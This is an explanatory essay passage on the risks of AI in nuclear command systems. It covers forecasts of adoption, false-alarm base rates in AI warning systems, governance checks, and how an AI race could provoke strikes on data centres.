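Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters whether the United States or China would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command system by 2028. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but a case counted only if it became public by 2038. One forecaster put the chance of it happening at 60% for the United States and 70% for China, and the chance of the public learning of it, if it happened, at 35% and 15%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 21% and about 10%, so low forecasts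 may partly reflect secrecy. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT and most of the progress that has made AI useful to armed forces.

Most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false, because real attacks are so rare. If an AI system reviews 1,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes one harmless signal in 10,000 for an attack, it will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. An officer who has seen the system make no mistakes for nine years may not treat the next alarm as probably false.

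Governments can reduce this danger by keeping older, independent systems to check the AI's results, as some of the forecasters expected. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 thought that a joint risk assessment and a halt to high-risk uses would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 20%. But a new president could quietly loosen the rules on what software may do, and a rival would have little chance of noticing. Governments that fear falling behind also have a reason to install such software before testing it properly.

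An AI race could also cause a nuclear crisis even if the nuclear command system contained no AI. If one country expected another to gain a decisive lead, it might attack the other's data centres while it still could. A new leader whose resolve rivals don't know might be especially likely to face or make a threat of this kind of attack. Inspections that showed neither side was close to a decisive system would weaken the case for attacking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, knowing that the race is close makes both sides less careful, so inspections would be safest as part of an agreement that also limited the race.
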